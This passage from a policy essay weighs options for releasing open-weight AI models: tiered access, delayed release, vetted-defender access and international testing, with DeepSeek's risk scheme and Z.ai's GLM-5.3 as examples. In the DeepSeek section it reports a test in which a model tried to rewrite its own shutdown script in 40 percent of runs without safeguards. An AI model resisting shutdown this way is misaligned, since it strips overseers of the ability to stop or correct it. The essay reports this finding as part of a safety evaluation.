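Smaller states also have to consider how to avoid depending on either superpower. Jaipragas advises them not to pick a side early. They gain from having both American and Chinese publishers, so a policy that made the United States more independent of China could leave smaller states with fewer choices. Such a policy could also reduce competition within the United States. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

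The two sides also disagree about facts, including whether China can turn free models into lasting power. Stout doubts it, because a company that gives its models away will find it hard to raise prices later. The House committee replies that this has begun, since new licenses require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements. A publisher can charge for its next model, but not for one people already have on the old terms. The committee says replacing a model can take months of work. That is a real burden, though much smaller than removing Huawei's equipment, which took years.

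How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is also disputed. Moonshot denies the accusation of distillation, and Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thinks Fable came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year while their developers' chip supply holds steady, distillation was probably important.

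By mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban. Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), and the House committee's first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative. The dispute may therefore lead to more open models. That would be good for states that want several suppliers, but an American model would be just as useful to a terrorist as a Chinese one with the same capabilities.

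### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Most models could stay open. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, developers might let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without getting the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to open at all, even if most of the world then has no access to them.

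DeepSeek adopted a version of this in December 2026. It sorts models into three levels for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

| Level | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | The usual safety tests |
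| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Proof that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's limits, and the committee's approval |

The model in the example would probably be at L2. DeepSeek tests models without the safeguards of its online service, because those don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tested by Concordia AI tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without such safeguards and 12 percent with them. The scheme's main weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management and departments, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need.

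Access tiers reduce misuse only if other publishers apply them too and approved users keep the weights secure. If 1,000 researchers have copies and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 63 percent. A sandbox avoids this risk, but its users depend on whoever runs it.

Restricted tiers do little for persistence among states, because a government that needs approval can lose it. Among firms, tiers might work better than either extreme, because open models in the lower tiers would hold down prices for routine work while developers could still charge a premium for the most advanced models. Communities would lose little if lower-tier models were good enough for schools and clinics, though the best models may be the ones that handle languages with few speakers well.

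### Delayed release

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on a test of building attacks against well-protected software, compared with 24 percent for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai therefore planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

Delaying a release is useful only if people learn or repair something in the meantime. Suppose publishing a safe model has a value of 10, publishing a dangerous one has a value of −1,000, and there is a 2 percent chance the model is dangerous. Publishing it at once has an expected value of about −10. If waiting three months reduces the benefit by a quarter but lets testers catch nine in ten dangerous models, the expected value rises to about 5. If nobody does anything in those three months, the expected value falls to about −13.

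Delaying the release of a model's weights stops helping once another developer publishes an equally capable model. If that happens one month into a two-month delay, the second month adds no protection. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that two months of restricted access made sense when open models were at least six months behind, but may not if the gap is closing. For biological dangers, a delay of a few months helps only if tests can show that the model is too dangerous to publish at all.

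Under the other meanings of stability, a delay does fairly little harm. If the developer waited two months, holders would have a model six months behind the best closed models instead of four, and it could handle tasks 35 percent as long as those models can, instead of 50 percent. Closed developers would have 50 percent more time to earn a premium, and communities could adapt the model slightly later. The effect on hostile neighbors is harder to predict, because advance notice gives the weaker one time to find allies but also sets a deadline for attacking first.

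### Access for vetted defenders

A developer could also give the model only to people who defend others. This works well for software makers like Mozilla, whose fixes to Firefox protect everyone who uses it, but badly for a hospital with old equipment, which has to protect itself and may not get access. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports a similar complaint from June 2026 that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage.

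Of the three compromises, this one does least for persistence. Whoever draws up the list can decide which states and companies will be well defended, and can remove them later. The compromise also does nothing for communities that want to adapt a model to their own values. Its benefits for peace depend on who is on the list, because an excluded rival state may see the arrangement as an attempt to get ahead.

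All of these arrangements raise the question of who should test the models and decide who gets them. A proposal in Just Security would let any model, American or Chinese, onto the US market once it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. That would protect American companies from unsafe products, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist from downloading a model that had failed. Requiring models to pass the tests before their weights are published would do more, but the requirement would have to apply in every country with a capable developer.

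If one government ran the tests, it could use them to keep other states behind, so those states would have good reason to refuse. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might run them instead. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global and include China, and he considers this possible for biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Agreement on hacking will probably be harder, since the US and Chinese governments both want to be good at it.
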